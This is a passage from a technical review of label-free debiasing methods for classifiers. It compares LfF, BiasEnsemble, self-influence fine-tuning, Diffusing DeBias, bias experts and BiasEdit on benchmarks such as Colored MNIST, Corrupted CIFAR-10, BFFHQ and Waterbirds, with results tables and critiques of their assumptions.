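Low prevalence matters because it creates a third kind of image, which Kuang and colleagues call bias-neutral. An example is a frog on a lawn in a dataset where lawns don't go with any particular class. The biased model can't use a misleading feature to classify such an image, so it learns to recognise the frog itself. Its loss on the image falls, and LfF then gives the image a low weight. If most images are neutral, the debiased model learns little from most of the data that shows what a frog looks like. Kuang and colleagues tracked LfF's weights on a version of Colored MNIST with one misleading colour and found that this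 happened.

The filter was tested on four versions each of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. In the severe version, each of the ten colours or types of damage has a usual class that accounts for 98% of its images. In the weak version, the figure is 50%. In the sparse version, only one of the ten has a usual class, again at 98%. The fourth version has no bias. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set, averaged over three runs.

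| Dataset and bias | Plain training | LfF | LfF with filter | DisEnt | DisEnt with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, severe | 53.38% | 64.59% | 67.57% | 67.45% | 68.53% |
| Colored MNIST, weak | 91.73% | 69.74% | 83.53% | 74.93% | 80.98% |
| Colored MNIST, sparse | 89.82% | 63.35% | 82.33% | 72.18% | 80.19% |
| Colored MNIST, none | 94.14% | 70.19% | 84.14% | 75.24% | 80.66% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, severe | 35.43% | 39.04% | 36.61% | 39.51% | 38.64% |
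| Corrupted CIFAR-10, weak | 64.29% | 55.44% | 53.98% | 56.06% | 57.20% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, sparse | 65.05% | 54.15% | 54.02% | 54.53% | 56.35% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, none | 67.91% | 52.04% | 55.64% | 58.50% | 58.57% |

Plain training performed best in every test unless the bias was severe. This is a serious problem for a method meant for people who don't know what bias their data contain, since they may not know whether there is any. On Colored MNIST, the filter closed much of the gap with plain training. Without bias, LfF scored 24 points below plain training, and the filter recovered 14 of them. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the filter made little difference.

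For the severe versions, Kuang and colleagues also report accuracy on aligned and conflicting images separately, which the original paper does not. On Colored MNIST, adding the filter to LfF mostly helped on aligned images, where accuracy rose from 57.16% to 73.61%. Accuracy on conflicting images rose only from 65.62% to 66.90%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the filter raised accuracy on aligned images by ten points but lowered it on conflicting images by about four.

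Results on three other datasets were mixed. On BAR at 5%, the filter added 0.67 points to LfF and 3.63 to DisEnt. On NICO, a set of animal photographs in which each animal appears more often in some settings than others, the filter lowered LfF from 51.69% to 44.09% and barely changed DisEnt. On Waterbirds, it raised LfF by about three points and lowered DisEnt by about three, similar to the pattern in Park and colleagues' tests.

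### Destroying the real feature instead

Kuang and colleagues trace the problem to the biased model learning the real task, so they propose making that task impossible for it. For most image datasets, they cut each training image into square patches and shuffle the patches before showing the image to the biased model. This destroys shapes but leaves colours and textures largely intact. The debiased model still trains on the normal images. The developer needs to know what kind of feature defines the class, which is usually obvious, but doesn't need to know what the bias is.

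BiasEnsemble's filter stops the biased model from learning the real task from conflicting images, and shuffling goes further by stopping it from learning the task from any image. On Colored MNIST without bias, shuffling raised LfF from 70.19% to 93.18%, almost level with plain training, while LfF with both shuffling and the filter reached only 90.02%. Under severe bias, LfF scored 68.00% with shuffling and 68.30% with both. So on this dataset, at least, the filter adds almost no benefit when shuffling is already used.

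Shuffling works less well on photographs of objects, which a network can partly recognise by colour and texture. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 without bias, LfF with shuffling reached 57.29%, more than ten points below plain training. In the sparse version of that dataset, patches of size 8 raised LfF's accuracy from 54.15% to 63.06%, but sizes 2, 4 and 16 changed it by little more than a point in either direction. A developer without an unbiased test set would have trouble finding the right size.

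## Other ways to detect bias when nobody has labelled it

BiasEnsemble estimates which images conflict with the bias, and uses those estimates only to exclude the images from the biased model's training data. Other label-free methods copy the images they identify as likely conflicts, give them extra weight or fine-tune on them. Most share LfF's assumption that a network learns the misleading feature first.

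### Two earlier methods

Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, trains an ordinary classifier for a few epochs (passes through the training data) and treats the images it misclassifies as bias-conflicting. It then trains a second classifier with extra copies of those images. If the first classifier trains for too long, it memorises the frogs on beaches, and the method no longer identifies them as bias-conflicting. Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, point out that the method still needs a validation set with bias labels to choose when to stop training the first classifier and how many copies to add.

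The biased committee method from 2022 is closer to BiasEnsemble. It also trains several biased classifiers, but it gives an image more weight in the main classifier's training the more committee members misclassify it. The committee learns from the main classifier as training proceeds, so it becomes less biased over time. In BiasEnsemble, the detectors vote only once, and the biased model is meant to stay biased throughout training.

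### Treating exceptions like wrong labels

Wrongly labelled images and bias-conflicting images both contradict what a model learns from the majority. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) therefore adapts self-influence, a tool for finding wrong labels, to find bias-conflicting images. Self-influence estimates how much a model's loss on an image would rise if the image were left out of the training set. If a dog photograph wrongly labelled "cat" were left out, the model would probably classify it as a dog, so its loss on the label "cat" would be high. Leaving out a correctly labelled dog photograph would change the loss little, because the model can learn the same label from the other dog photographs.

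Retraining once per image would take far too long, so the score uses an approximation:

self-influence(z) = gᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on image z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The score is high when an image has a large gradient for parameters that the rest of the data constrain only weakly. Jung and colleagues compute the score for the network's last layer only, to save time.

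The ordinary self-influence score often works badly on biased datasets. In their first tests, Jung and colleagues selected as many top-scoring images as there were bias-conflicting ones, and usually fewer than 25% of the selected images were bias-conflicting. Unlike a dog labelled "cat", which shares little with the cats, a frog on a beach still looks like other frogs. Once the model has learned something about frogs, the other frogs help it classify this one, and its self-influence falls.

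They solve this by computing the score before the model learns much about frogs. They train a network for only five epochs and use GCE to keep it focused on the misleading feature. The table shows the share of selected images that were bias-conflicting in further tests. The ordinary score usually did better in these tests than in the first ones.

| Dataset | Conflicting share of training set | Ordinary self-influence | With GCE and early stopping |
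|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 31.94% | 92.08% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 39.35% | 82.86% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 37.91% | 44.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 63.33% | 38.33% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20.19% | 50.45% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.17% | 60.48% |

The new score is usually better, but it did much worse on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 0.5%. According to the paper, both scores in this comparison used five epochs of training, so the differences probably come from GCE alone.

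To get a cleaner list, Jung and colleagues take the 100 highest-scoring images in each class from each of three networks with different random starting points, and keep only the images that appear on all three lists. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1%, one list of 1,000 images contains about 249 bias-conflicting ones. The overlap of three lists has about 267 images, of which 182 are bias-conflicting. Keeping only the overlap removes about a quarter of the bias-conflicting images and almost nine tenths of the others.

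The last step takes a model already trained, either normally or with another debiasing method, and fine-tunes it for 100 steps on this list, mixed with other training images whose loss is weighted a tenth as much. It updates all layers, because Jung and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer was not enough under strong bias. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning, on the unbiased test set for Corrupted CIFAR-10 and on bias-conflicting faces for BFFHQ. For Waterbirds it shows worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

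| Starting model | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | BFFHQ, 0.5% | Waterbirds, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 24.91% → 33.47% | 53.53% → 56.00% | 68.74% → 87.64% |
| LfF | 31.15% → 35.29% | 55.33% → 57.13% | 75.27% → 87.85% |
| DisEnt | 31.26% → 33.53% | 52.07% → 56.60% | 77.57% → 87.12% |
| SelecMix | 40.14% → 46.18% | 63.07% → 65.80% | 74.72% → 89.67% |

The gains on Waterbirds are large, but those on BFFHQ are about the size of the uncertainty in the averages. Jung and colleagues did not test BiasEnsemble. They used the model from the final epoch, which is more realistic than choosing the best test result.

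Like LfF, this method would probably emphasise images that are actually mislabelled, because it looks for useful images with a tool designed to find labelling errors.

### Training the biased model on generated images

Ciranni and colleagues accept BiasEnsemble's premise that training on bias-conflicting images makes the biased model less biased. They train the biased model without any real images from the dataset, whereas BiasEnsemble tries to filter out only the bias-conflicting ones.

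Ciranni and colleagues first train a diffusion model on the biased dataset. This kind of model learns to remove noise from images, and can then produce new images by starting from pure noise. Given the class "young" in BFFHQ, it should produce mostly young women. The researchers then generate 1,000 images per class and train the biased model on those alone.

Ciranni and colleagues argue that their diffusion model amplifies the bias in its training data. A model that reproduced the data faithfully would still generate some exceptions, about one in twenty for their version of Waterbirds. Two annotators checked the generated images, and word counts from automatic captions also showed the expected backgrounds and genders. Even if some exceptions remain, the biased model can't memorise the real photographs that are most useful for training the debiased model, because it trains on generated images.

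Ciranni and colleagues use the biased model in two ways:

- **As a labeller.** It classifies the real training images. An image counts as bias-conflicting if the model gets it wrong and its loss is more than three standard deviations above the mean. These guesses replace the bias labels in group DRO, an existing method that concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.
- **Inside LfF.** It replaces LfF's biased model and stays fixed, while the debiased model trains with the usual weights w(x).

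The scores for older methods come from papers that used the same versions of the datasets.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | BAR, average | BFFHQ, bias-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 62.60% | 51.85% | 60.13% |
| LfF | 78.00% | 62.98% | 62.97% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.80% | 68.53% | 62.20% |
| Group DRO with true bias labels | 91.40% | – | – |
| Diffusing DeBias as labeller | 90.81% | 70.40% | 74.67% |
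| Diffusing DeBias inside LfF | 91.56% | 72.81% | 70.93% |

On Waterbirds, both versions roughly match group DRO with true labels. The paper doesn't compare them directly with BiasEnsemble. Its 74.67% on BFFHQ looks close to the 75.08% for LfF with the filter, but its training set had 0.5% bias-conflicting faces instead of 1%. The two papers also use different versions of BAR.

The BAR result also complicates the explanation, because Ciranni and colleagues used the original BAR, whose training set has no bias-conflicting images. The gain therefore can't come from keeping such images out of the biased model's training data. Perhaps a model trained on typical generated scenes has higher losses on unusual real ones, which then get more weight.

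Ciranni and colleagues also report that the biased model distinguishes aligned from conflicting images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. If those figures cover the whole training set, they are weak evidence of good detection, since labelling every image as aligned would score 95% and 99.5%.

### What the methods cost and what they need to know

| Method | What it does with suspected bias-conflicting images | Main extra cost | What the developer has to choose or know |
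|---|---|---|---|
| BiasEnsemble | Removes them from the biased model's training set | 5,000 steps on top of 50,000 | Confidence threshold and length of detector training |
| Just Train Twice | Adds copies for a second classifier | One short training run | Stopping point and number of copies, chosen with bias labels |
| Biased committee | Gives them more weight | Several classifiers beside the main one | Size of the committee |
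| Self-influence | Fine-tunes a finished model on them | About 13 minutes on Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Number of images to select per class |
| Diffusing DeBias | Gives them more weight or labels them for group DRO | About 14 hours for the diffusion model on BFFHQ | That the bias is strong enough for generated images to follow it |

Jung and colleagues report that their method takes 12.54 minutes, compared with 22.55 for plain training and 33.64 for LfF. But this excludes the time needed to train the model they fine-tune. If they start from a plain model, the total is about 35 minutes, slightly more than LfF.

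Apart from Just Train Twice, these methods don't require the developer to know what the bias is, but knowing its strength helps. On a version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with no correlation, plain training scored 76.03% and LfF 63.42%. Fine-tuning the plain model with self-influence lowered its accuracy to 73.57%. Selecting 2,000 images per class instead of 100 raised it to 76.14%, but a developer would have to know the bias was weak to choose that number.

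Diffusing DeBias did not lower accuracy in a similar test on ordinary CIFAR-10. Its two versions scored 84.16% and 83.87%, against 83.26% for plain training. This is encouraging because LfF with the filter fell far below plain training in Kuang and colleagues' unbiased tests, but it is only one dataset.

### Can a biased model be too biased?

*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests different degrees of bias amplification on text. In its main task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Two misleading cues are negation words, which often accompany contradictions, and words that appear in both sentences, which often accompany implication.

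For each possible answer, Jeon and colleagues train a "bias expert", a small classifier that only separates that answer from the other two. They multiply its loss on examples with that answer by q^α, which has the same form as the factor in GCE. Here q reflects how confidently another small model gives the correct answer. Setting α = 0 turns amplification off. With α = 0.2, an example with q = 0.9 keeps 98% of its weight and one with q = 0.1 keeps 63%. For examples with the other two answers, they use (1 − q)^α so that the expert doesn't learn those answers' biases. The main model then learns little from examples that the experts answer confidently.

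Without amplification, the main model scored 70.0% on HANS, a test set in which cues such as shared words are unreliable. At α = 0.2 it scored 72.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed. Above 0.2, accuracy fell on both test sets. The effect was modest, as HANS accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about one point across the settings. Jeon and colleagues suspect that high amplification makes the main model's updates too small, and suggest either a moderate α or a higher learning rate.

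They also varied how long the experts trained, reasoning that experts trained for less time would focus less on the bias. With experts trained for 2,000 steps, the main model scored 83.8% on ordinary data and 68.0% on HANS. With fully trained experts, it scored 82.7% and 72.6%. So stronger bias in the experts improved the main model's accuracy on the exceptions but slightly lowered it on ordinary examples.

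These results support amplifying the bias but not making it as strong as possible. Similarly, stricter voting in BiasEnsemble removed more bias-conflicting faces from BFFHQ but lowered accuracy. The best degree of amplification also seems to depend on the task, since Jeon and colleagues chose α = 0.01 for checking facts and 0.3 for recognising paraphrases. The bias experts helped with images too, raising the biased committee's accuracy on BAR from 62.0% to 64.2%.

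### Label-free debiasing in 2026

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) removes parts of a normally trained network by learning an on-off switch for each neuron or filter, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. The switches are trained to keep the network accurate, with extra weight on bias-conflicting images, and to make the misleading feature harder to read from the network's internal features.

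Their main experiments use true bias labels. The label-free version trains a second network for one epoch and uses its predictions as bias labels, much as Just Train Twice uses early errors. On Biased MNIST, which has digits on coloured backgrounds, the label-free version scored 90.4% when 99.7% of images were bias-aligned, almost matching the 90.8% with true labels. Plain training scored 66.1%. On CelebA, with hair colour as the class and gender as the misleading feature, the label-free version raised accuracy from 76.5% to 87.5% and roughly halved the computation needed to run the network. But the CelebA result averages the three best runs and uses a validation set to choose the switches. Accuracy was 85.1% when the switches were not chosen this way.

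The method can only keep what plain training has already learned. When 99.9% of the images in Biased MNIST were bias-aligned, plain training scored 10.0%, the same as guessing. Removing neurons raised this to only 15.7%, even with true bias labels.

If every training image follows the bias, reweighting has no exceptions to emphasise. *BiasEdit* (2026) creates them. A vision-language model lists the visible attributes in each image. For each class, the method considers only attributes that make the class more likely, and picks the one that is most informative about whether an image belongs to that class. In BFFHQ, this gives "woman" for young people and "man" for old people. An image editor then turns a young woman into a young man, or into an old woman with the label "old". A plain classifier trains on the original and edited images.

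The researchers compared this method with LfF and BiasEnsemble on training sets with no bias-conflicting images. They chose each model by its accuracy on held-out images from the same biased source. Each table cell gives accuracy on bias-conflicting images, then on bias-aligned ones.

| Method | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 37.96% / 99.32% | 20.03% / 97.32% | 21.74% / 95.09% |
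| LfF | 39.52% / 97.88% | 30.35% / 83.45% | 39.91% / 83.47% |
| LfF with filter | 34.20% / 90.53% | 40.12% / 71.62% | 63.11% / 48.37% |
| BiasEdit | 62.46% / 98.93% | 59.04% / 96.91% | 58.28% / 91.49% |

BiasEnsemble improved accuracy on bias-conflicting images in two of the three datasets, but it lost so much accuracy on bias-aligned images that its average was below plain training on all three. With no bias-conflicting images in the training data, its filter can only reject unusual bias-aligned images.

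The same researchers also tested BFFHQ with 1% bias-conflicting faces, and this result matters more for BiasEnsemble. When they chose each model by its accuracy on bias-conflicting test images, LfF scored 65.72% on those images and LfF with the filter scored 73.53%. When they chose by ordinary validation, LfF scored 54.64%, LfF with the filter 55.60%, plain training 54.54% and BiasEdit 69.40%. The filter's gain therefore shrank from almost eight points to about one when they didn't use the test images to choose the model.

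BiasEdit depends heavily on outside knowledge, because the vision-language model must be able to name the misleading feature and the editor must be able to change it. The editing also needs a GPU with about 50 GB of memory. Correlation alone can't show which features are misleading, so although the method excludes the class name itself, it could still pick a feature that helps define the class, such as wrinkles for "old".

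The gain was smaller on less controlled data. On a set of web photographs of doctors and nurses, BiasEdit raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 43.98% to 53.08%, but lowered it on bias-aligned images from 92.42% to 88.34%.
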